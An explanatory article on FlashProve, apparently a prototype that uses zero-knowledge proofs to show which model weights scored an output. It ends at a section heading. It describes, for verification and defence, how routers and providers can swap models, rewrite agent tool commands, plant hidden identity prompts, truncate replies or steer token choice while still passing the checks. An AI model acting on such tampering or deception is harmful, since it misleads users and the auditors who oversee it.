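# How Anthropic's FlashProve proves which AI model produced an output

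## Why a user cannot tell which model answered, and what FlashProve is

FlashProve is an open-source research prototype for proving which AI language model produced a given output. The company that runs the model (the provider) first publishes a short value that fixes the model's exact contents without revealing them. It can later attach a mathematical proof to an output, showing that the model with those contents produced it. The recipient can check the proof on an ordinary processor without a copy of the model. Researchers call this provable inference, where "inference" means running a trained model to get an answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released FlashProve with academic collaborators on 2 November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters that anyone can download.

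### What the client receives

Most users of large language models send prompts to a provider that runs the model. They do this through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet, and get back text and a model name. The name is whatever the server's operator puts there. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on another proof system for language models, writes that such a client "receives text and nothing else".

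A routing service is a company that offers many providers' models through one API and passes each request on to one of them. Suppose a customer sends it a 900-token prompt and asks for Llama 4 Maverick. (Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, usually words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able".) The reply is labeled Llama 4 Maverick, but the customer cannot tell whether Maverick wrote it.

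A user cannot reliably tell which model answered from the quality of the reply, because many models can write a competent answer to an ordinary prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judgement from the output alone unreliable even when the output is good. Sending the same prompt to a trusted copy of Maverick and comparing the replies does not work either, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites an experiment in which the open model Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs with its randomness setting at zero.

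Patterns across many replies can help identify a model. Parikh could pick the right model out of 94 with 92.5% accuracy from forty one-word answers to questions like "Name a sound". But such a test only identifies the model behind an endpoint (the address at which one provider serves one model) during the test. It doesn't show which model wrote a single reply that the customer already has. An endpoint may also swap the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats swapping a small share of requests as both hard for an auditor to detect and economically sensible, since the provider saves money while most replies stay genuine.

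Asking the model for its name does little better. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 replies (8%) named the exact model, and 63 (25.2%) named a model from a different vendor. Even consistent replies could be wrong. All ten replies from Claude-Sonnet-5 named GPT-5, and all ten from DeepSeek-V4-Flash named gpt-4o-mini. Yan and colleagues scored the replies against the model name in the API request, so a reply marked wrong could also be a correct one from a substituted model. That would be a strange explanation for Claude-Sonnet-5, but a client with only one such reply could not rule it out.

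Earlier evidence suggested that self-reports were somewhat more reliable. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, though none ever gave its exact model name. Even if models always identified themselves correctly, self-reports would not help much against a dishonest operator, who can put a hidden line such as "You are Llama 4 Maverick, made by Meta" before the customer's prompt. Hidden text of some kind is already common. Parikh found that a one-line question used 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7, compared with 12 with GPT-4o.

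### Where a substitution can happen

The router is the first place where a customer's request can be misdirected. It ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider, so the full prompt and reply are readable inside the router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that routers are designed to work this way, which means that nobody can tell from the outside whether a response is exactly what the provider sent or a substitute. A router can profit from this by charging for a large model, quietly sending the request to a small one, and keeping the difference.

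The provider behind the router has the same motive and more ways to act on it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for a different proof system, lists a good number of them:

- a smaller or distilled model when demand is high (distilled meaning trained to imitate the larger one)
- a more coarsely rounded copy of the advertised model
- skipped layers
- a truncated prompt
- a reduced budget for reasoning
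- a cached answer to somebody else's similar question

Something like this seems to have happened with Llama 4 Maverick. In October 2026 Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a large routing service, and 92 of them matched the model they claimed to serve. One endpoint listed as Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 instead, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates. The endpoint also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. Its billing is perhaps the strongest evidence, because each model family splits text into tokens differently. The question "What is today's date?" is 15 input tokens on Maverick and 20 on Gemma 4, and this endpoint charged for 20. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint. On the day of the audit,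 four of ten Maverick requests that let OpenRouter choose the provider returned that endpoint's token counts, so an ordinary customer could easily have been routed to it.

A mismatch can occur without fraud. Another of Parikh's four exceptions, an endpoint for Kimi K2.5, appeared to be serving the right model with its reasoning mode turned off. A provider may also update a model in good faith, but the change still matters to anyone who relies on tests of the old version. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes this point about auditors, who need to know whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators examined or a modified version to which the evaluators' results no longer apply.

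An attacker can also change the answer against the provider's wishes. Someone who breaks into the provider's server, or an employee there, might tamper with the model. An attacker might instead alter the token stream, the sequence of tokens on its way to the customer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites two studies of this. Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in real use that could steal secrets or manipulate the commands that AI agents send to their tools. Luo and colleagues showed that an intermediary can rewrite a response after the model generates it and before the agent acts on it. Such a change could make a coding agent delete a file.

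### The terms a proof depends on

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that distinguish it from other models of the same design. A toy model might compute a score as 3 × a + 5 × b, where a and b describe the text so far and the weights are 3 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 4 makes it a different model of the same design, and for a = 2 and b = 1 the score drops from 11 to 10. Maverick has 400.7 billion weights by Solberg's count. Providers often round weights to save memory, for example storing 0.7312 as 0.75. The rounded (quantized) copy usually keeps the original's name, although it is strictly a different set of weights. Anthropic's own tests used a heavily rounded copy of Maverick from a third party. Asking whether Maverick produced an output is therefore vaguer than asking whether an exact set of weights did, and mathematics can answer only the second question.

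A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. A toy example is the remainder after division by 97, which turns 1,234 into 70 and 1,235 into 71. This is a poor hash function because 1,331 also gives 70, and anyone can find such a collision in seconds. A cryptographic hash function typically has around 10^77 possible outputs, and changing one digit of the input scrambles the whole output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, or to work back from an output to its input. FlashProve uses BLAKE2b, a standard cryptographic hash function.

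With a hash function one can build a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose Ana and Ben are on the phone, and Ana has to fix a number from 1 to 10 before Ben guesses it. Ana picks 7, adds a long random string to it, hashes the two together and reads the result to Ben. After Ben's guess, Ana reveals the number and the string, and Ben recomputes the hash. Ana cannot switch to 8, because that would take a second input with the same hash; the commitment is binding. Ben cannot work out the 7 beforehand; the commitment is hiding. (The random string matters. Without it Ben could hash all ten numbers and see which one fits.)

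A FlashProve provider commits to its weights without ever revealing them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes the commitment as a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. The provider computes this fingerprint in an offline phase, before it proves anything. In the online phase, it produces a proof for each request, and each proof refers to the fingerprint.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim about hidden information is true without revealing the information. In a well-known example, Ben is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. Ana wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same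 colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty right answers therefore give Ben good reason to believe that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

The game has the properties that a system like FlashProve needs. *Completeness* means that a verifier accepts an honest prover's proof. In the game, Ana passes every round if the balls do differ. This property protects an honest provider from false accusation. *Soundness* means that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. The game illustrates this, although a one-in-a-million chance would be far too high for cryptography, where a cheat may try billions of times. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. A company that keeps its weights secret needs this property so that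 repeated proofs don't gradually reveal them.

FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short, so the customer does not have to repeat the model's computation to check it. "Non-interactive" means that the provider sends one file instead of going through twenty rounds of exchange, and the outputs of a hash function replace Ben's unpredictable choices. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, who cannot break the hash function. Anthropic expects this reliance on hashing to hold up against quantum computers as well.

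### What Anthropic released

FlashProve comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. The announcement has eight authors: Roy Rinberg and Alex Allain of Anthropic; Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg of the Swiss university EPFL; Miranda Christ of MIT; and Rahul Dalal and Ben Mayer, who took part through Anthropic's fellowship programmes. Chiesa is also affiliated with StarkWare, a company that builds related proof systems.

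The release consists of a working code base and a technical report. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it contains the prover, two verifiers, computer-checkable formal proofs about the protocol, and a specification, all under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It does not include model weights, so anyone who wants to repeat the Maverick tests has to download them separately under Meta's licence.

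The version of FlashProve that Anthropic has published is a prototype, though the company has in mind uses ranging from consumer products to checks on AI regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic's description of the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Anthropic does not maintain the code, so a business that wanted to build on FlashProve would have to maintain it itself.

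### A proof, as opposed to a signature or a hardware certificate

Before the release, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, which it described as a way of "signing" a model's outputs. The word is a little misleading. An ordinary digital signature on the sentence "Maverick wrote this reply" shows that the holder of a certain key made that statement and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against someone who tampers with the reply in transit, but not against a provider that lies, because the provider can sign a false statement. As Song objects, the signature comes from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

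A hardware certificate, or attestation, is harder to dismiss. A special chip certifies the software running on it. Anthropic has also worked on this, under the name Confidential Inference, with servers that can prove they are trustworthy before they handle sensitive data. The customer no longer has to rely on the provider's claim, but has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and hope that nobody with physical access to the machine has found a way around them.

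With a zkSNARK, the customer doesn't have to trust the provider or the chip maker, and anyone can check the proof at any later time. The guarantee depends on the cryptographic assumptions and on the programs implementing the mathematics correctly. Suppose the provider behind the router has published a commitment and sends a proof with its reply to the 900-token prompt. FlashProve can handle up to 1,024 tokens in total, which leaves 124 for the reply. The customer runs the verifier, and it accepts the proof.

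The customer still needs some reason to believe that the commitment is to Maverick's weights and not Gemma 4's, because this fingerprint of the weights does not reliably show which model it belongs to. A missing proof would have shown very little, because most routers and providers do not offer proofs. What an accepted proof rules out depends on the exact statement it proves, which under FlashProve's default settings covers only one token of the reply.

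## Settling what the proof must state

A zkSNARK proves that a fixed relation holds between public inputs, which the verifier sees, and private inputs, which only the prover has. A valid proof establishes only that relation, so if the relation doesn't include a date, for example, the customer learns nothing about the date.

### The statement in symbols

FlashProve's default statement concerns a single token, the one that comes next after a given sequence of tokens (the window). 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese news article based on the technical report, lists what a client needs for the check: the commitment, the input, the output and the proof itself. The model's architecture is not secret either. So the public inputs are:

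- C, the commitment to the weights
- A, the architecture, including the rules for doing each step in whole numbers
- x, the tokens of the window, at most 1,024 of them
- t, the token that supposedly comes next

The private inputs are W, the weights, and r, the random string that hides them inside the commitment. The relation has two conditions:

1. Commit(W, r) = C
2. t has the highest score in F(A, W, x)

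Here F(A, W, x) is the list of scores that the model computes after reading the window, one for every token in its vocabulary. The intermediate values stay private too. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning some of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights and send each token through only one of them, plus a block that all tokens share. According to 孙, the proof hides which of the 128 blocks the model used but still checks that it was the right one.

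Adding a second token to the toy model from the previous section shows why the relation needs both conditions. Suppose the old formula, 3 × a + 5 × b, scores "yes", and 4 × a + 2 × b scores "no". With a = 2 and b = 1 as before, "yes" gets 11 and "no" gets 10, so the provider can prove that "yes" comes next. If the provider secretly changes the 5 to a 3, "yes" drops to 9 and "no" has the higher score. The second condition now holds for "no", but the first fails because the altered weights no longer match C.

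A zkSNARK is also an argument "of knowledge", which means it shows that the provider actually has a set of weights matching the commitment, not just that one exists. This matters because the commitment and its one-off proofs take up only 6.24 MB, while the weights in Anthropic's test take up about 232 GB, so many other sets of numbers must share the same commitment. For any t, at least one matching set probably puts t first, so a proof that such a set exists would be almost worthless. But nobody knows how to find a second matching set, so a provider that has one must be using the weights it committed to.

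### Why a hidden system prompt does not fit

The verifier needs every token of the window, because changing any one of them could change which token the model ranks highest. Zero knowledge in FlashProve protects the provider's weights but doesn't hide the conversation from the verifier. A customer who wants to convince a third party must therefore share the prompt and the checked output along with the proof.

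This is awkward for providers that put a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) before the customer's text. If the provider adds 50 tokens of instructions to the 900-token prompt, the reply depends on all 950 tokens. Revealing them all lets the customer check the proof, but also read the instructions. If the provider keeps the instructions secret, it can only offer a proof about the customer's 900 tokens, which Maverick never received on their own. That proof may fail because the instructions changed the answer. It may also succeed by luck, if the same token ranks first with and without the instructions, in which case the customer has a valid proof but doesn't know there was a hidden prompt.

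Solberg sets a strict rule for Sable, which has the same difficulty. The client must tokenize the text itself and receive the full sequence, including any system prompt. It rejects a proof over a sequence whose beginning is hidden. A FlashProve customer should do the same. If the customer's program accepts whatever window the provider supplies, a line like "You are Llama 4 Maverick, made by Meta" could go unnoticed even though it is visible. The program should compare the window with the prompt the customer actually sent, allowing for the formatting markers that chat models need, such as the one that opens the user's turn.

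All of this text counts towards the limit of 1,024 tokens. The hidden text that Parikh found on Grok 4.7 would be too long for a FlashProve window. Some models also write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and that would have to go into the window too.

A different statement could avoid this. In Song's FlashProve-Next, the provider commits to its hidden prompts as well as its weights, and the hidden prompts and reasoning are private inputs to each proof. The customer could then be sure that the provider had used the committed prompt without knowing what it contains.

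### The one-token check

In Anthropic's main test, each proof checked only the first token after the prompt. Say Maverick's supposed reply to the 900-token prompt is 100 tokens long. The provider runs the integer model over the 900 tokens to score every token in the vocabulary, then proves that the reply's first token has the highest score.

The customer learns that this one token is Maverick's top choice, assuming the commitment is to Maverick's weights. The statement doesn't cover the other 99 tokens, so a dishonest provider could run Maverick for the first token and Gemma 4 for the rest. It could even use Gemma 4 for the whole reply, because two models often start a reply with the same word. If both start with "The", the proof is valid.

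Moving the check to the end of the reply doesn't help much. The window would then consist of the prompt and the first 99 tokens of the reply, and the proof would show that Maverick ranks the 100th token first among possible next tokens. But the proof takes its input as given, and the input now includes those 99 tokens, so the proof would be just as valid if Gemma 4 or a person had written them.

A customer who wants this strict test for all 100 tokens needs 100 proofs, with windows from 900 to 999 tokens. At the 18.78 MB and 17 seconds per proof that Pogorelec reports, they would require about 1.9 GB of downloads and 28 minutes of checking. Spot checks would reduce both. The customer could wait for the reply, then ask for proofs of ten random positions. If 30 of the 100 tokens were not Maverick's top choice, there is about a 2% chance that all ten checks would miss them. The strict test only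 makes sense if the provider uses greedy decoding, since otherwise an honest reply will fail some of the checks too.

### The whole-reply check

FlashProve also has an optional policy that covers every token of a stored reply with a single proof. For the running example it works like this:

1. The provider puts the prompt and the stored reply together in one window of 1,000 tokens.
2. It runs the integer model over the window once. The model only looks backwards, so its scores after token 900 are the ones it would have used to choose the first token of the reply, its scores after token 901 are the ones for the second, and so on.
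3. It tests each of the 100 reply tokens against the scores at that point.
4. It proves that it did all of this with the committed weights and that every token passed.

The extra coverage adds almost no work, because a single pass gives the scores for all positions. 孙 reports that Anthropic's team found no measurable difference in proving time between the two policies.

Step 3 uses a more lenient test than the one-token check. Solberg describes it as "a looser criterion than greedy choice" but doesn't give the cut-off. It could accept any of the few highest-scoring tokens, or any token whose score is within some margin of the highest. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a score of 9.1, "Sydney" 7.4 and "Melbourne" 5.0. Greedy choice allows only "Canberra". Accepting the top two tokens would also allow "Sydney", as would a margin of 2 points.

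The proof's value depends on the exact rule, so anyone who relies on a whole-reply check should look up the rule in the code of the verifier they are running. The technical report may differ from that code, since Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally specified protocol and the running code match.

The test is lenient because the stored reply normally comes from the model as the provider serves it, which sometimes ranks tokens differently from the integer model. If the top token differed between the two with a probability of only 2% at each position, independently of other positions, a strict test would reject 87% of honest 100-token replies.

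An accepted whole-reply proof shows the customer that each of the 100 tokens is acceptable under Maverick's weights, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is much stronger evidence than a proof of one token, but its strength depends on how often another model's tokens would pass. If each token from Gemma 4 independently had a 95% chance of passing, a 100-token reply would pass about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token, it would pass 37% of the time. These per-token chances are made up, and the real ones would vary with the task as well as the cut-off. Two models will agree on nearly every token when copying out a list, but not when writing a short story. Measuring how often tokens from likely substitutes pass would be useful, since the soundness of the proof system doesn't determine this.

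### What a valid proof leaves open

Most chat services pick each token at random, with better odds for tokens with higher scores, instead of using greedy decoding. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check this random sampling. As a result, honest replies can fail the one-token check. If the top token has a 60% chance of selection, an honest provider will pick a different token 40% of the time and will have no valid proof for it.

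The whole-reply check can accept too many replies. If the criterion allows two tokens at 20 of the 100 positions, more than a million different replies pass, and the statement doesn't require the provider to choose among them fairly. Suppose a customer asks for a hotel recommendation and Maverick gives two hotels almost equal probability. The provider could always pick the one that pays it a commission, and every reply would come with a valid proof.

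To rule this out, the statement has to include the source of the randomness. Sable hashes a random number from the client together with the commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings to produce a seed that determines every random choice. Say three tokens have weights of 6, 3 and 1. A draw from 0 to 5 selects the first token, 6 to 8 the second, and 9 the third. If the seed gives a 7, only the second token is valid. A server could still influence the output by refusing requests until it gets a seed it likes, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

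A provider can also cut a reply short. The whole-reply check tests tokens one at a time, so if a 100-token reply passes, its first 60 tokens also pass, and FlashProve will accept them as a complete reply. This could seriously harm a user who reads "You can take these two medicines together" when the full sentence continued "unless you have kidney disease".

Sable prevents this with a stopping rule. The reply must either end with the token that marks the end of the model's output or reach a maximum length specified in the statement, and the end token may not appear earlier. A FlashProve customer could get some of the same protection by asking for an additional one-token proof, with the prompt and the whole reply as the window and the end token as the claimed next token. If that proof is valid, stopping there was the committed model's top choice. However, an honest provider that samples at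 random may not always be able to supply this proof, and a provider whose reply hit a length limit cannot.

A valid proof also does not show that the answer is true. The relation compares a token with the scores that the weights give it, and does not check facts. If the committed weights put "Sydney" first as the capital of Australia, the provider can prove that wrong answer. If somebody has slipped a false document into the prompt, Maverick may repeat what it says, and the proof will still be valid because Maverick does respond that way to that prompt. Song likewise lists the truth of results from outside tools among the things that FlashProve-Next does not protect.

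Finally, the proof does not show when or on which machine the text was generated. The FlashProve provider sends the reply first and keeps a complete record, and separate hardware later repeats the computation to make the proof. The statement mentions neither the machine that answered the customer nor the one that repeated the computation. Suppose the provider sends a reply from Gemma 4 on Monday. On Wednesday it can run Maverick over the same text, and if every checked token passes, it gets a valid proof.

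Song calls this trick "laundering" and says it doesn't save computing power, because repeating the computation afterwards takes at least as much as honest inference. That argument holds if the provider has to prove every reply. But if customers rarely ask for proofs, the provider could use the cheap model for everything, run Maverick only when someone asks, and blame a technical fault whenever the check fails.

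Customers can at least establish the earliest possible date of a proof themselves. The prompt is a public input, so a customer who puts a fresh random string in it knows that nobody could have made the proof before that string existed. Dates matter for one use Anthropic proposes, in which a regulator asks a company for proofs of the inference it ran during a certain period. The regulator would need random strings like this or other records to establish when the inference ran. 孙 adds that such proofs could show that the inference happened, but not that the company wasn't training another model at the same time.

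### Does it prove which model wrote the answer?

People describing FlashProve usually claim more than this. According to the headline of Constantin's article, it "can prove which AI model really answered you". Pogorelec writes of a proof that "one specific language model generated one specific reply", and Anthropic writes in its own summary that a provider can prove "that each response was produced by that model".

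The phrase "the answer" is wrong for the default policy, which covers one token, so for a 100-token reply it overstates the coverage a hundredfold. The phrase is accurate enough for the whole-reply check, except that the provider may have cut the answer short.

The proof establishes how the committed weights score a text, but not which model actually wrote it. For many customers this difference matters little. If all 100 tokens were Maverick's top choices, the reply is exactly what Maverick would have written with greedy decoding, even if a smaller model drafted it. Some services save time by having a small model propose tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The difference matters more under the looser criterion, because the small model or an attacker may have chosen among the acceptable tokens. An investigator who needs to know what was running on a particular server on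 a particular day can't establish that from the proof.

The proof does not rule out other models, although "which model" suggests that it does. Maverick and Gemma 4 could both put "The" first after the same prompt, and if both providers had published commitments, both could prove it. The proof also refers to a commitment, not a name.

A provider could accurately label the one-token check this way: "We hold the weights behind commitment C, and the integer model with those weights ranks this token first given this window." For the whole-reply check, it could write: "We hold the weights behind commitment C, and the integer model with those weights rates each token of this text as acceptable under the stated cut-off, given the tokens before it." Both labels refer to the integer model, which differs slightly from the model that answered the customer.

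## Rewriting the model in exact integer arithmetic

Providers normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every step. FlashProve's proofs are about exact equations between whole numbers, so a provider must first replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This integer model doesn't always choose the same token as the original.

### Why floating-point results vary

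A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of leading digits and the position of the point, as in 3.14 × 10^5. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of the additions:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

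GPUs usually keep more digits while they add, so the errors are much smaller in practice. But Maverick does billions of multiplications and additions for each token, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model picks. That affects the rest of the reply, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Results vary largely because of the circumstances of each run, which Solberg lists as the GPU program, the shape of the batch and the order of additions. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the program may group the additions differently for 3 requests than for 30, so a customer's reply can depend on how busy the server was. People often attribute the varying order to a GPU's many parallel units finishing at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this doesn't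 fully explain it. Multiplying the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

One could in principle prove a floating-point computation exactly, but the statement would have to specify one GPU program and one order of additions, and the proof would have to check every rounding. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order.

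### Converting Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic's team started from a rounded public copy of Maverick with 4-bit weights, 孙 reports. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and a separate scale gives the size of one unit. With a scale of 0.25, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 3, which stands for 0.75. The numbers that pass between the model's layers must also be converted to integers, and every operation on them must use integer arithmetic.

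Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which consists of many dot products. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 3 and −5 in units of 0.25, and the inputs are 12 and 4 in units of 0.1. The dot product is 3 × 12 − 5 × 4 = 16 in units of 0.025, which is 0.4.

The next layer takes inputs in units of 0.1, so the integer model divides 16 by 4 and gets 4. If the dot product had been 18, the result would have been 4.5, and the model would need a rule for whether to round it to 4 or 5. Either rule works if it is fixed in advance and both the prover and verifier use it.

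Some steps need more than multiplication and addition. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, uses the exponential function. Normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size, needs a square root and a division. FlashProve handles such steps with lookup tables of whole numbers worked out in advance. A toy table for the exponential function might begin like this:

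| Input, in units of 0.5 | Output, in units of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| −1 | 607 |
| −2 | 368 |
| −3 | 223 |

For the scores 0 and −2, the table gives 1,000 and 368. Dividing each by their sum, 1,368, gives proportions of 0.731 and 0.269. The proof must show that every input-output pair the provider used is a row of the table, so it would fail if the provider claimed an output of 500 for −2.

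Tables lose some precision because each input has to be rounded to the nearest row. An input of −1.4 units is rounded to −1, which gives 607 instead of the correct 497. A real table would have many more rows, but it would still have to round some inputs.

### Finite fields and wrap-around

The proof system does its arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which you can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The simplest kind uses the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 is 13, and 96 serves as −1 because 96 + 1 is 0. Finite fields suit proof systems because the numbers stay within a fixed size and the usual rules of algebra still hold.

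FlashProve uses the Goldilocks prime, 2^64 − 2^32 + 1. Numbers below it fit into the 64-bit words that ordinary processors handle, and its form makes the remainders from dividing by it quick to compute.

The model's rules use ordinary whole numbers, but in the field a result that reaches p wraps around to a smaller number. The toy model scores "yes" as 3 × a + 5 × b and "no" as 4 × a + 2 × b. For a = 10 and b = 15, "yes" gets 105 and "no" gets 70, so "yes" should come next. In the field with p = 97, the 105 becomes 8 and "no" wins. A provider could then prove the wrong token even while using the right weights.

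A larger prime leaves more room for large sums. Solberg calculates that a dot product of 32,768 pairs of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2^29, or 537 million. The Goldilocks prime is about 34 billion times that, while the 31-bit primes that some provers use for speed are only about four times that.

Size alone isn't enough, because the provider supplies some of the numbers in the proof and could choose any element of the field. For example, to show that 18 divided by 4 rounds to 5 (with halves going up), a provider could supply a result q and a remainder r, and the proof could check that 18 + 2 = 4 × q + r, with r between 0 and 3. The correct values are q = 5 and r = 0. But with p = 97, a cheating provider could replace the 5 with 29, because q = 29 and r = 1 also pass the check (4 × 29 + 1 = 117, which wraps around to 20).

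Checking the size of q as well prevents this. If q is at most 23, then 4 × q + r is at most 95 and cannot wrap around, so only the correct values pass. Without this check, a provider could cheat the same way with the Goldilocks prime, using a much larger false q. A proof system needs a limit on every number the provider supplies, because one missing limit could let a false computation through.

### How often the integer model chooses a different token

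Anthropic's team compared the integer model with the 16-bit model on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. According to Solberg, the two models' greedy tokens (their top choices for the next token) differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. At each position, both models were given the same existing text up to that point, so a disagreement at one position doesn't carry over to the next.

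A mismatch would affect later tokens if each model wrote its own reply. If mismatches occurred independently at these rates, two replies to the same prompt would have an even chance of diverging within the first 7 to 10 tokens.

The 6.8% and 9.4% rates combine the effects of two changes, from 16-bit to 4-bit weights and from floating-point to integer arithmetic. A provider that served the same 4-bit copy in floating point would probably see fewer mismatches with the integer model. The rates may also differ for chat replies or code. Song expects mismatches on long sequences and where the choice between tokens is nearly tied, and some kinds of text have more near-ties than others.

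A mismatch rate doesn't show how good the integer model is, because it counts a harmless change, such as "large" instead of "big", the same as a harmful one, such as a 7 instead of a 1 in a calculation. Task benchmarks, which score a model's answers to test questions, would help to distinguish harmless mismatches from harmful ones, but Anthropic's team ran none. Solberg ran benchmarks for Sable, whose integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test. That suggests conversion needn't make a model much worse, but it is weak evidence about Maverick, a different model with more coarsely rounded weights.

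The proof can't fill this gap, because the statement it proves doesn't involve the original 16-bit model. A provider whose conversion had ruined the model could still prove all its outputs. Customers should ask for benchmark results for the integer model itself, since Maverick's published scores are for a different version.

### When an honest reply fails the check

Suppose an honest provider serves the ordinary 16-bit Maverick with greedy decoding and uses the integer model only for proofs. If the WikiText-2 rates applied to its replies, it couldn't prove the first token in about 1 in 15 cases at the lower rate and 1 in 11 at the higher. Completeness doesn't help in these cases because it covers only true statements, and it is false that the integer model ranks this token first.

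The more positions a customer checks, the more likely an honest provider is to fail at least one check. If mismatches are again assumed to be independent, a customer who spot-checks ten positions would see at least one failure 51% of the time at the lower rate and 63% of the time at the higher rate.

A single failed check is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but the customer could count failures over, say, 100 checks spread across many replies. The honest provider would fail about 7 to 9 of them. A substitute that differed from the integer model's top choice at 30% of positions would fail about 30, so the customer could usually tell the two apart with a cut-off of around 18 failures.

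This loses much of a proof's appeal, because the customer again has to judge a pattern of failures. It also works badly against a provider that uses a substitute model for only some requests. If the substitute answered one request in ten, the failure rate would rise from 9.4% to about 11.5%, and the customer would need well over a thousand checks to be confident of the difference.

Failures can also leak information because, as Song points out, whether a provider can produce a proof depends on hidden values inside the model. From each failure, the customer learns that the two versions disagreed at that point, probably because two tokens had close scores. A long record of missing proofs could therefore leak information about the weights, even though the proofs do not. Song's target for FlashProve-Next is at most about one honest failure in a million replies.

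The cleanest solution is to serve the integer model to customers. Solberg argues that a provider must do this for exact proofs to describe what it serves. An honest greedy reply then always passes, however busy the server is, and a failed check means something went wrong. This also answers Song's complaint that such proofs concern "a fixed-point reference model invented for the proof", since that model would now be the product. The provider loses some of the 16-bit model's quality, though nobody has measured how much for Maverick, and needs serving software that reproduces every integer rounding exactly. It could limit the quality loss to customers who want proofs by offering them the integer model as a separate endpoint.

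A provider that wants to keep its floating-point model can use the looser criterion of the whole-reply check, but it has to be very loose. For 99% of honest 100-token replies to pass, each token can fail only about 0.01% of the time. With a mismatch rate of 6.8%, the cut-off would have to accept all but about 1 in 700 mismatches. Widening the cut-off also makes it easier for another model's tokens to pass.

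The remaining option is to prove that the floating-point computation stayed within known error bounds, as Song does in FlashProve-Next. The provider doesn't have to change its serving software, and honest replies pass as long as the bounds are right. But any tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also lets a provider skip work that affects the result as little as rounding does. FlashProve-Next also checks only a random sample of the computation, and with its default settings a provider could skip just under half the computation in every reply and still pass.

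Serving the integer model is the best of these choices for a customer who needs a failed check to be meaningful, provided the model's benchmark scores are good enough for the job. A customer using a floating-point service should agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate and measure the mismatch rate on the kind of text the service will produce.

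## Committing to the weights

Before it can prove anything, the provider must fix the integer model's weights in a commitment. It encodes the weights, mixes in random numbers to hide them, hashes the result to one short value and publishes it. According to Solberg, FlashProve uses Reed–Solomon codes, which add redundancy to a list of numbers, and Merkle trees, which hash a long list in stages.

### Encoding the weights

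The toy model has four weights: 3 and 5 for "yes", and 4 and 2 for "no". If we plot them as heights at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, exactly one curve of degree at most 3 passes through all four points. At positions 4 to 7, the curve's heights are 1, 3, 10 and 24. The Reed–Solomon encoding of the weights is the list of all eight heights: 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, 3, 10, 24. Any four of these values determine the curve, and therefore the other four. QR codes use the same method so that a phone can read them even when they are smudged.

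FlashProve needs the encoding because a proof examines only a few positions. If the provider committed to an unencoded list of 400 billion weights and then computed with one of them changed, a few random checks would almost certainly miss the change. The encoding spreads the change across many positions. Two different curves of degree at most 3 meet in at most three points, so two different sets of four weights give encoded lists that differ in at least five of the eight places.

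### Hiding the weights

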